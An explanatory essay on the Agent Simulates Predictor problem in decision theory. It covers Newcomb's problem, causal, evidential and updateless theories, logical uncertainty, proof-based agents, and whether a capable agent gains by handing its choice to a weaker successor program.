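# Handing a decision to a weaker successor when facing a predictor

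## How computing power can cost an agent a million dollars

Agent simulates predictor (ASP) is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. In ASP, the agent has enough computing power to work out, before choosing, what the predictor did. Under some theories of choice, this ability leaves it poorer than an agent that cannot do the calculation. One proposed remedy is for the capable agent to hand the decision to a less capable program. Judging that remedy requires understanding why the ability does harm, which goes back to Newcomb's problem.

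### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a reliable predictor has already put either $1,000,000 or nothing in it. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the four possible outcomes:

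| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. But if the predictor is reliable, the agent will almost certainly end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the top left is a thousand times better. Nozick saw a conflict between two principles that most people would accept separately. Dominance (take the option that is better whatever the state of the world) favours two-boxing, while maximising expected utility, with probabilities that depend on the choice, favours one-boxing. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes decades of debate over this and similar problems, with no consensus.

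### Three theories of choice

Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act would cause. In Sjölander's notation, the causal agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(U(*a*)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and left alone everything that the act does not cause. Such an intervention would not change the contents of the opaque box. So if the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*. Causal theorists know that one-boxers leave richer, and reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their side with airline passengers. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't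 make anyone rich.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to pick the act that would be the best news. The agent maximises E(U|A=*a*), its expected utility conditional on its doing *a*. For an agent 95% confident in the predictor, the textbook calculates the expected value of one-boxing as 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and of two-boxing as 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. By the same formula, one-boxing is ahead whenever the agent's confidence exceeds 50.05%, though the textbook does not give this threshold.

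Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent thinks of itself as an algorithm, and of the world as a larger program that calls this algorithm, perhaps in several places. It chooses the output that would give the best results across all the places where something depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is one such place. If the algorithm outputs "one box", an accurate model of it does too and the box is full, so the agent one-boxes. The link between agent and model is logical, not causal. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that such links arise whenever others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do, even if they are right only 90% of the time.

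An agent is called "updateless" if it follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, instead of revising its probabilities after an observation and choosing again. This can change its choice when both boxes are transparent. According to the forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, causal and evidential decision theory are both said to take both boxes there, since an agent that sees the million dollars learns nothing more about the box from its own choice. An updateless agent can still leave the $1,000 behind, because the predictor fills the box for agents that would.

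### Uncertainty about what one could calculate

In this theory, the agent compares outputs by judging what each would imply for the rest of the world-program, but no real agent can work out every implication. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, without specifying how it works, and called handling this uncertainty an open problem.

This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what we already know but that we have not yet computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose program we know. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and thinking cannot remove it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, we may reasonably give each answer a probability of 1/2 until we do the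 calculation, which settles the matter without any new observation of the world. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true statement about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

A prediction can be a fact of this sort. If an agent knows the predictor's program and inputs, "the predictor expected one-boxing" is a statement about the output of a known computation. The agent can be unsure of that output until it runs the computation, after which it assigns the output probability 1 or 0. Dai's theory, as he stated it, makes the agent updateless about what it observes but not about what it computes.

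### Drescher's version

Gary Drescher built a problem on that gap in April 2010. He distilled it from earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cases that showed the same difficulty, which he credited to Wei Dai and others. In 2011, with Drescher's permission, Vladimir Slepnev brought the problem from a specialist mailing list to the public forum LessWrong and added his own formal model. The discussion of ASP goes back to Slepnev's post.

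In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent uses updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor in full. Many discussions of Newcomb's problem assume the reverse. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for example, recommends one-boxing against a predictor that closely simulates the chooser's thoughts. Drescher's predictor could not do that, because the agent has more computing power, but it may be able to predict the agent's choice anyway, just as a person can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to foresee a single move.

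Suppose the agent runs its simulation and reads off the prediction. One of the two possible predictions now has probability 1, and a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever else the agent conditions on. In symbols,

P(full | one-box) = P(full | two-box) = P(full),

and this common value is either 1 or 0. The argument for one-boxing needed the first two terms to differ. In the textbook's example they were 0.95 and 0.05, and the whole advantage of £899,000 came from that gap. With the gap closed, the agent compares two cells in a single column of the table. If the box is full, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, they pay nothing and $1,000. The agent two-boxes in either case, for the same $1,000 that moves a causal agent.

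The predictor can work this out without simulating anything. It knows that the agent uses updateless decision theory, that the agent has the computing power to find out the prediction, and that such an agent two-boxes once it knows the prediction, whatever the prediction is. So it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation shows an empty box, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent gets $1,000,000 if the predictor can see that it would one-box.

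Evidential theory faces a similar problem in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays £100,000, and asks why evidential theory recommends paying. On the figures above, an agent that sees the contents will take both boxes, and an agent sure to take both can expect only £51,000. An agent that stays ignorant can expect £950,000, or £850,000 after paying the fee. In ASP the agent can't pay to stay ignorant, because its own computer reveals the contents.

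The same difficulty arises in a bargaining game, which Slepnev also listed as an open problem. Two players each write down a sum of money, and each gets what they wrote unless the two sums add up to more than $10, in which case both get nothing. Two equally capable players can presumably settle on $5 each. But a weak player facing a much stronger one can demand $9, knowing that the stronger player will work this out and ask for the remaining $1, since that is the most it can still get.

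### Whether the problem contradicts itself

One participant in the 2011 discussion thought the set-up was incoherent because the prediction seems both to track the agent's choice and not to track it. They argued that we work out what the predictor does by assuming it foresees the agent's two-boxing, but work out what the agent does by assuming the simulated predictor would behave the same whatever the agent decided.

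But the predictor is right throughout. It predicts two-boxing, the agent two-boxes, and the agent's simulation correctly shows this prediction. The two assumptions in the objection concern different comparisons. The prediction depends on the kind of agent, because the predictor would have filled the box for an agent whose decision theory led it to one-box. But once this agent has finished its simulation, it treats the prediction as a known constant, so it holds the prediction fixed when it compares its two options. That may be a mistake, but it would be a flaw in the agent's decision theory, not in the description of the problem.

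The same distinction explains why the predictor could not have been right by predicting one-boxing. This agent would have discovered a full box and taken both, and the prediction would have been false. A prediction of two-boxing is the only one that the agent's own behaviour makes true. (An agent that cared more about proving the predictor wrong than about money could do the opposite of any prediction it managed to compute, and no predictor would be reliable against it. Drescher's agent only wants the money.)

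Drescher's short statement leaves a technical problem implicit. If the agent is certain that the predictor has predicted two-boxing, and certain that the predictor is never wrong, then it is certain that it will two-box. One-boxing then has probability zero, and as Soares and Fallenstein note in their criticism of evidential theory, probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the more general observation that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know its own action, which makes it hard for the agent to reason about the alternatives. Drescher's argument works if the agent is certain of the prediction, having computed it, but believes the predictor is only very accurate. It can then still consider one-boxing, as an unlikely act that would leave it with an empty box.

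Another critic dismissed the case by comparing the predictor to a rock. The critic argued that the predictor's output does not depend on the agent's decision, that the problem merely stipulates a "two-boxing rock", and that an agent facing such a rock should take both boxes. But the predictor reached its output by reasoning about the agent. The output is independent of the decision only in updateless theory's sense of "depend". Whether an agent should use that sense to make decisions is the question at issue in ASP, so the theory's own verdict cannot settle it.

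### Letting something weaker decide

Someone suggested to Slepnev that if running the simulation causes the loss, the agent could simply not run it. He answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that gets this case right automatically, not to solve this one case. He said the existing formal versions of updateless theory had no concept of "stop thinking". An intention to stay ignorant also helps little unless the predictor can rely on it, and the predictor knows that the agent has the means to find out and a decision theory that uses whatever it finds.

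Drescher concluded that another decision theory would serve the agent better, provided that it leads the agent to one-box in this case and that the predictor can work out that it will. The second condition is necessary because an agent that one-boxes on impulse, after the predictor expected it to two-box, gets nothing.

Even firm two-boxers can accept a good part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two camps, in which a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that evidential agents can bind themselves in advance only if, before they learn what is in the boxes, they fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit. An agent that could simulate its predictor would learn their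 contents by finishing a calculation.

In the remedy examined here, the capable agent, the *parent*, prepares by arranging for a weaker program to decide, rather than trying to keep its own decision theory from using what it could compute. It may rewrite itself into a less capable program, or leave the choice to a limited copy or subagent. The program that chooses is the *successor*, and giving it the decision is the *hand-over*. The hope is that a successor unable to work out the prediction will remain uncertain about it and so will see one-boxing as the better choice, and that it will be simple enough for the predictor to recognise it as a one-boxer and fill the box.

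## What makes a successor weaker in the way that matters

A successor can be weaker than its parent because it runs for fewer steps, has less data (for instance, no copy of the predictor's program), or reasons badly. It may also start from weaker axioms, so that there are truths it cannot prove however long it runs. The parent's trouble in ASP comes from running the predictor's program to the end, which a successor with too few steps cannot do. A successor without the program cannot do it either, however fast it is, and faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which, as Sjölander states it, the agent knows the set-up but not the prediction.

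A successor that reasons badly is less useful than one that only lacks the ability to simulate its opponent. In the bargaining game, the weak player who demands $9 cannot simulate the stronger player but, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, reasons correctly about how the stronger player decides. A player who misunderstood the opponent might have settled for $5, or demanded $9 from an opponent who would not give in.

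### Axioms against computing power

More computing power and stronger axioms both let an agent prove more, so the two are easy to confuse. Two 2015 posts by the pseudonymous contributor orthonormal distinguish them. Both are listed on the *Agent Simulates Predictor* page of the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site.

The posts use two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) for the whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC is much stronger. It proves everything PA proves about numbers, and also that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. PA cannot even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions. Both can express statements about programs, such as "the agent one-boxes".

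The agent decides by searching for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this sum". It searches first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it two-boxes. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise. Searching for longer proofs takes more steps, so a limit on proof length represents a limit on computing power.

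In the case that goes well, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length N, and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The agent has the better axioms, and the predictor has more computing power. Because the agent's search has a limit, it is certain to stop, and a PA proof can establish what the agent chose by writing out its computation line by line. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it also proves that whatever PA proves about the choice is true. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box exactly when it finds such a PA proof, so ZFC has a short proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and another that two-boxing pays $1,000.

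The agent first looks for a proof of a $1,001,000 payoff. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would two-box, and ZFC could prove this by following the agent's computation. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then, the agent finds no such proof and looks for a proof of a $1,000,000 payoff. It finds the proof that one-boxing pays this amount and takes only the opaque box. PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor has filled the box.

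With the proof systems swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches PA proofs of any length. The predictor always stops, so a PA proof can trace its computation and establish whether the box is full. If it is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is the first thing the agent looks for. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove a higher payoff for either action. The agent two-boxes in both cases. A ZFC proof of this fits within length N, so the predictor finds that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, as in Drescher's version.

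The follow-up post, which credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor, replaces the length limit with halting oracles. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells at once whether a given program will ever stop, and so whether a statement has a proof. One side gets such an oracle for ZFC, and the other gets a more powerful oracle but weaker axioms (PA plus every true statement that all numbers pass some finite check). As before, an agent with ZFC one-boxes and gets the million, while an agent with the more powerful oracle faces an empty box and two-boxes. So the result does not depend on cutting off the search at an arbitrary length.

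The agent with the stronger axioms got the million, so greater strength is not always harmful. The agent that lost had more computing power than the predictor, but it used PA, which cannot rule out that a predictor using ZFC proves falsehoods. So even when the agent sees that the predictor expects two-boxing, it cannot conclude that it will two-box, and one-boxing remains a possible act that would pay nothing. One commenter on the post allowed that two-boxing might even be right for an agent in that position, but still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000, when it might have proved both (one of them vacuously) or neither.

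A participant in the 2011 discussion of Slepnev's similar model suggested that the predictor has an unfair advantage, because its axioms can be used to prove that the agent's are consistent, but not vice versa. But the same participant pointed out that if each set of axioms could prove the other consistent, both would be inconsistent. And without its advantage, the predictor could not prove what the agent will do.

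### The other two combinations

The 2015 posts stop at these two pairings. One can extend the reasoning to the others, though neither post does so.

Suppose the agent has both the stronger axioms and the longer search. If the box were full, the predictor would have found a PA proof that the agent one-boxes. But the agent would complete the predictor's computation, prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and two-box. PA would then have proved something false, so the box must be empty, and the agent can get at most $1,000. Being able to prove that the predictor is right doesn't help an agent that can also out-compute it.

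If the agent instead has both the weaker axioms and the shorter search, it cannot follow the predictor's computation to the end. But it also cannot use the argument that tied its choice to the prediction, because that argument requires proving that the predictor is sound. If it finds no proof about any payoff, it takes both boxes by default.

| | Agent searches less than the predictor | Agent searches more than the predictor |
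|---|---|---|
| Agent's axioms prove the predictor's sound | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | Gets at most $1,000 |
| Agent's axioms do not | May find no reason to one-box | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

So a parent that designs its successor on these lines should cut its computing steps and leave its axioms alone.

Cutting steps also needs care, because the successor has to decide within the time that the predictor can follow. In the limited predictor problem, another variant from the same forum discussions, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent has not finished by then. An agent that searches through proofs one by one can fail this problem. Suppose N is a large random number with no short description. The predictor's program has to contain N, which takes about log N bits, and any proof about the set-up has to quote that program, so the proof is even longer.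 Searching all proofs up to that length takes exponentially many steps in the length, which is more than N, so the simulation ends before the agent finds a proof that favors one-boxing. If N has a compact definition, such as a few stacked exponentials, a short proof can exist and the agent can finish in time.

An agent with a halting oracle is far more powerful than the proof-searcher that ran out of time, yet it one-boxes and gets the million in the same problem. Its oracle answers at once, so the agent's running time is short and it can prove that it is. This result requires that N be above some minimum and that the predictor be able to run the agent's code, including its oracle calls.

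### A weak successor can still two-box

Suppose the parent hands the decision to a causal decision theorist with very little computing power. This successor cannot work out the prediction, so it assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to the box being full, whereas the parent's simulation had led the parent to assign exactly 0 or 1. But causal decision theory recommends two-boxing whatever that probability is, so the successor two-boxes. The predictor can easily predict this, so the box is empty.

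Soares and Fallenstein give a parallel case in which two identical agents with equal computing power play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If a causal agent thinks its copy will cooperate with probability *p*, it values cooperating at 2*p* and defecting at 2*p* + 1. It therefore defects whatever *p* is, without needing to foresee the copy's move. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

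In an illustration that goes back to Drescher, a friend can see into the opaque box, and you ask which choice will leave you richer. The friend would say "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so you know the answer before you ask. A causal agent acts on that advice without hearing it. Hiding the contents from the agent makes no difference, since it already knows what it would do if it could see them.

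A successor that decides by evidential or updateless theory can respond to its own uncertainty, but only if the uncertainty has the right shape. Let *a* be its probability that the box is full if it one-boxes, and *b* its probability that the box is full if it two-boxes. It prefers one box when

$1,000,000*a* > $1,000,000*b* + $1,000,

which means that *a* − *b* must be greater than 0.001. (This follows from the payoffs in Newcomb's problem.) The parent had *a* = *b* because it knew the prediction. But a successor can also have *a* = *b* because it knows too little. If it has no idea how the predictor works, and gives a full box probability 1/2 whatever it does, it will take both boxes just as the parent would. It has to be unable to work out the prediction and still understand that the prediction goes with its choice.

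### A strong successor can still get the million

A program whose only instruction about the boxes is to take the opaque one will find that box full, because the predictor can read the program and prove what it will do. Adding computing power doesn't change the result. The program could simulate the entire predictor, print the prediction, and still follow its instruction to take one box. According to a reply in the 2011 discussion, the same point applies to proofs. The agent fails because it uses the proof about the prediction, and an agent that generated the proof and then ignored it would succeed. The updateless agents of the time had no rule that would let them ignore it.

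A powerful agent can also one-box without a fixed rule, if the prediction stays tied to its choice. Another formal model from the forum, based on an idea of Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, shows how in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor in this model runs the agent's own program, and the agent has a halting oracle that tells it what some formal system can prove. The agent follows three steps:

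1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. For each action, the agent finds a payoff that the system proves would follow.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff.

The odd first step stops the agent from learning its own choice too early. If the system proved "the agent does not one-box", the agent would one-box, making the proven statement false. A sound system therefore cannot prove this statement. It can still prove, from the code of the problem alone, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. Despite its enormous power, the agent cannot prove in advance what it will choose, and it cannot prove what the prediction is either, because the same program produces both. In ASP, the predictor runs a different, shorter computation, which the agent can complete before choosing.

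To get the million, the successor must one-box, either because it follows a fixed rule or because it treats the prediction as depending on its choice, and the predictor must be able to derive that it one-boxes. Weakness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, but limiting the successor's computing power can help with both conditions, since a small program is easier to analyse and cannot finish simulating the predictor as its parent can. One commenter explained the predictor's side by saying that strategies based on simulating the predictor are opaque to it, while strategies based on high-level reasoning are transparent. ASP therefore differs from the usual form of Newcomb's problem in that how the agent reaches its choice matters, as well as what it chooses.

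Some would deny that a program with a fixed rule decides anything. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. They also show that a reasoner can reach a wrong conclusion when it asks what such a program ought to do. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and a reasoner looks for proofs of what would result from each output. Because the program provably never outputs "Medium", and a false premise implies anything, the reasoner can prove "if the program outputs Medium, the best possible outcome results". It may then recommend Medium even though High would be better. A parent avoids this mistake if it compares the results of installing different programs, rather than asking what a fixed program would get by doing something it never does.

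### What handing over is not

The parent could keep all its power and decline to use it. Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance of working out what it will do. If the predictor can prove that the agent will stop early, this has the same effect as a hand-over, and a built-in limit on proof length would be one way to make that provable. With a limited successor, the predictor only needs to know what the program can compute, whereas with a capable agent that holds back, it needs to know that nothing in the agent's way of deciding will lead it to go on and finish the simulation.

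The parent could also commit itself to an act, but then it has to know which act to choose. If it hands the decision to an uncertain successor, it only has to trust how the successor reasons. The successor still makes the choice, and takes one box because that looks better to it. Handing over to a program with a fixed rule to one-box amounts to a commitment, since the program has nothing left to decide.

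Making oneself irrational may look like the same manoeuvre. Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons*, under the name "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting his children one by one in five minutes unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. Ignoring the threat is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the robber knows that the family could report his car and so has a reason to kill them anyway. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them, and he responds to torture just as irrationally. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only run.

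Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but not that what he does under the drug is rational. He rejects the claim that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational. Parfit (2001) later argues against the view that an act is rational whenever it comes from the disposition that it was best to have. It can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it when one knows that doing so will be disastrous.

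The drug and the hand-over both work because of what the other party can see. The robber gives up because he can tell that threats won't move the man, and the predictor fills the box because it can tell that the successor is a one-boxer. Parfit notes, when discussing promises, that a selfish person may do best by seeming trustworthy and breaking promises in secret, but that this fails if nobody can deceive anyone. A parent would likewise do best with a successor that looks like a one-boxer and then takes both boxes, but this won't work if the predictor can derive the successor's real choice.

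A powerful program with a fixed rule most closely resembles Parfit's drugged man. It can work out that the box is full and can see the other $1,000, yet it leaves the $1,000 behind. On Parfit's view, the parent could be rational to build such a program even if leaving the money is irrational. An uncertain successor that decides by evidential theory can still respond to reasons, unlike the drugged man. It takes one box because, given what it knows, that choice has the higher expected payoff. A causal theorist will still call the choice a mistake, but would say the same of anyone who one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

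Such a successor also doesn't need to believe anything false. Parfit describes a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the arrangement, or he would know the belief was false. The successor, by contrast, only has to lack one piece of knowledge until it has chosen.

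## When handing over the decision works

Suppose a parent learns that it faces ASP. It builds a successor and gives it the choice, and the successor takes one box. This earns the million only if the predictor expected all of it, from the parent's decision to hand over to the successor's choice. Working backwards from a full box gives five conditions. The forum posts on ASP do not set them out as a list, but they follow from the payoffs and from what the predictor has to know:

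1. The parent decides to hand over before it has computed the prediction.
2. It reaches that decision by reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow.
3. The predictor can derive what the successor will choose.
4. The successor one-boxes.
5. The parent cannot take the decision back.

The predictor fills the box only if it expects whoever makes the final choice to one-box. If the parent can take the decision back, it will, because by then it will have finished its simulation and will see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty, so the parent gets $1,000, just as it would have without a successor. The parent also gets $1,000 if the successor keeps the decision but will foreseeably take both boxes.

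A hand-over can also leave the parent worse off. If the parent hands over after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, or if the successor chooses in a way the predictor cannot analyse, the predictor relies on what it knows about capable agents and expects two-boxing. The successor then takes an empty box and gets nothing. It is also not enough for the predictor to understand the agent. In both proof-searching cases in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the first of orthonormal's 2015 posts, the predictor derives the agent's choice correctly but fills the box only for the agent that one-boxes.

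The parent must hand over the decision before it has computed the prediction, because afterwards it has no reason to. Whether it has a reason before then depends on its decision theory and on when the predictor made the prediction.

### Before and after the prediction

The easiest time to hand over is before the predictor examines the agent. If the parent installs a one-boxing successor, the predictor will find a one-boxer and fill the box, so the successor will get $1,000,000. If the parent keeps the decision, the predictor will find a two-boxer and leave the box empty, so the parent will get only $1,000. Even a causal decision theorist can count the full $999,000 difference as a gain from handing over, because installing the successor causes the predictor to fill the box.

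One forum participant asked a few people who two-box in Newcomb's problem to imagine writing a program that would choose for them, with the predictor reading its source code before filling the boxes. They said they would write a program that one-boxes.

At this stage the parent can think for as long as it likes, because the predictor will examine the successor and does not need to follow the reasoning that produced it. The parent's ability to simulate the predictor even helps, since it can run the predictor's program on each candidate successor and install a one-boxer that the predictor will recognise as one.

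However, a causal parent would not want its successor to one-box in every case. If a predictor has already filled or emptied a box, installing the successor cannot change the contents, so the parent would instruct the successor to take both boxes. This applies to ASP as Drescher posed it, because the predictor has already acted.

Suppose the prediction exists but the parent has not yet computed it. If the parent keeps the decision, it will finish the simulation and take both boxes. Let *f* be the parent's probability that the box is full if it hands over to a one-boxer, and let *k* be its probability that the box is full if it keeps the decision. Handing over is worth $1,000,000*f*, and keeping the decision is worth $1,000,000*k* + $1,000, so handing over is better when *f* − *k* is greater than 0.001. A successor's own beliefs must satisfy the same inequality for it to prefer one box.

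For a causal parent, *f* equals *k* because handing over the decision cannot affect what is already in the box. Handing over to a one-boxer therefore costs $1,000. An evidential or updateless parent can link the prediction to its own decision. If it thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way it decides, then *f* is 0.99 and *k* is 0.01. Handing over is then worth $990,000, and keeping the decision is worth $11,000.

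This parent reasons that the predictor probably foresaw the hand-over, because the considerations behind it were simple enough to foresee. It doesn't think that handing over causes the box to be filled. If the parent had reached the same decision by a calculation that the predictor couldn't follow, the hand-over would be little evidence about the prediction, and *f* would fall towards *k*.

Once the parent has finished the simulation, *f* and *k* are both 1 or both 0. Whatever the box holds, a one-boxing successor would get $1,000 less than the parent could. If the parent had to hand over anyway, it would build a two-boxer. The predictor can work this out about any parent that waits until it knows what the box holds, so the box will be empty. Only a parent that disregards what it has computed would still install a one-boxer, and such a parent could take the single box itself.

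The table shows how much a parent would expect to gain by installing a one-boxing successor instead of keeping the decision, assuming the predictor is almost never wrong.

| When the parent hands over | Causal parent | Parent that links the prediction to its hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines the agent | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| After the prediction, before computing it | −$1,000 | About $999,000 |
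| After computing the prediction | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

### The restraint that the parent already needs

In ASP, the parent is usually in the middle row, where the predictor has made its prediction but the parent has not yet computed it. To hand over the decision then, the parent has to stop thinking and act, even though it could learn what is in the box by thinking longer. If it cannot stop, it will finish simulating the predictor and find no reason to hand over.

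But a parent that can stop does not need a successor at that moment. It could immediately decide to take only the opaque box, and it would be making the same comparison between an early, foreseeable decision to one-box and two-boxing later. The successor was meant to supply a restraint that the parent lacked, but the parent already needs that restraint to hand over the decision.

An earlier agent could build a parent that can stop in time. But if the earlier agent can also compute the prediction, it has the same problem, because it too must stop before computing it. This regress ends at an agent that acted before the predictor examined anything, or at one whose designers built it to stop early.

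A participant in the 2011 discussion similarly argued that if the agent has already made up its mind when it runs the simulation, its key choice came earlier, and asking about that choice returns us to the standard Newcomb's problem. But the agent gains from the earlier choice only if it had not computed the prediction when it made that choice.

The one remaining use of a hand-over here is to make an early decision last. The parent may have to wait before it can take the boxes, and its computer keeps running while it waits. It may favour one-boxing now, but it will want both boxes once it has calculated the prediction. If it hands over the decision while it still favours one-boxing, what it learns later makes no difference. The hand-over therefore suits a parent that can put off calculating the prediction for a moment but not for long.

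In some versions of ASP, the agent has to simulate the predictor. One forum participant proposed a version in which the agent gets nothing unless it outputs the full simulation before naming its choice. Another replied that the agent could commit to one-boxing in the first part of its output and complete the simulation in a later part. The predictor would simulate the agent as far as the commitment, then prove that nothing the agent computes later can change the choice.

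This agent needs to trust that it will produce a correct simulation, because otherwise the commitment gains it nothing. Proving this about the whole agent may be hard, so the same respondent suggested giving the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. This reverses the usual hand-over, because the subroutine does the long computation while the agent keeps the decision.

In a harsher version, the description of the problem is encrypted, and the agent must simulate the predictor to get the key. It therefore never understands the problem without already knowing the prediction. The respondent had no good answer at first, then suggested that the agent might use the simulation to read the rules but not to reason about the predictor. A parent could hand over the decision before decrypting anything, as a general precaution, but its successor would also have to run the simulation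 to read the rules.

### Choosing what program to become

Wei Dai proposed a decision theory that builds self-modification into every choice. He described it on a private mailing list in January 2011 under the name UDT2, and later republished it in the forum post *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. An agent using UDT1, his original updateless theory, picks an output for the input it has received. With a revision called UDT1.1, the agent picks a complete mapping from every possible input to an output. With UDT2, it picks a program to turn into and how long to think before doing so.

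Dai's motivating example was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless agents with very unequal computing power. Agent A must decide within 10^100 computation steps, while agent B has far more, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A and so learn A's move. B will then defect, for the same reason that the agent in ASP takes both boxes.

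Dai thought that A should instead turn itself into a program he called K. This program simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B then simulates A, it learns that A has become K and can easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. With the payoffs used earlier, B gets 2 by becoming K and at most 1 by refusing, so B becomes K too and both cooperate.

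Dai's theory differs from UDT1 in two ways. The agent's options are all the programs it could become, and the agent accounts for the consequences of the time it spends deciding. Dai had no exact formulation, but his sketch uses the mathematical intuition module from his earlier theory, the component that supplies probabilities for logical facts. The module runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent evaluates what would happen if it now became each program it could become, and becomes the one with the highest expected utility. One option is to let the module run for another period and then evaluate the options again.

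Dai wrote that he thought UDT2 also solved ASP, but that he would skip the details "unless someone asks". One commenter said they were curious and asked who the "Gary" in the post was. The only reply identified him as Gary Drescher, so Dai's solution does not appear there.

The solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma does not carry over directly to ASP. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's computing power does no harm because B's simulation reveals a conditional program, and A's final move still depends on what B does next. In ASP, the agent's simulation reveals the prediction itself, which is already fixed. If UDT2 solves ASP, it must do so by letting the agent choose when to stop thinking.

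The following reconstruction is not Dai's. Suppose that the first interruption comes early, before the module has simulated the predictor. The module thinks that if the agent switches to one-boxing now, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, and that if the agent keeps thinking, there is a 99% chance that the predictor expected it to finish the simulation and two-box. Becoming a one-boxer now is therefore worth $990,000, while thinking for another period or becoming a two-boxer now is worth about $11,000. So the agent becomes a one-boxer at the first interruption. The predictor only has to follow a short calculation to foresee this, so it fills the box.

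All of this depends on when the agent first interrupts the module. UDT2 lets the agent choose how long to think, but only once it interrupts the module, and Dai's sketch doesn't specify how long the module runs before then. If the module finishes the simulation first, it outputs the same probability of a full box for every program the agent might become, and the agent takes both boxes. If the module stops almost at once, its output may not yet reflect the correlation between the prediction and the agent's choice. The parent's need for restraint therefore becomes a question of how long the module should run before the first interruption. The same question arises for agents that choose a policy with a briefly run logical inductor.

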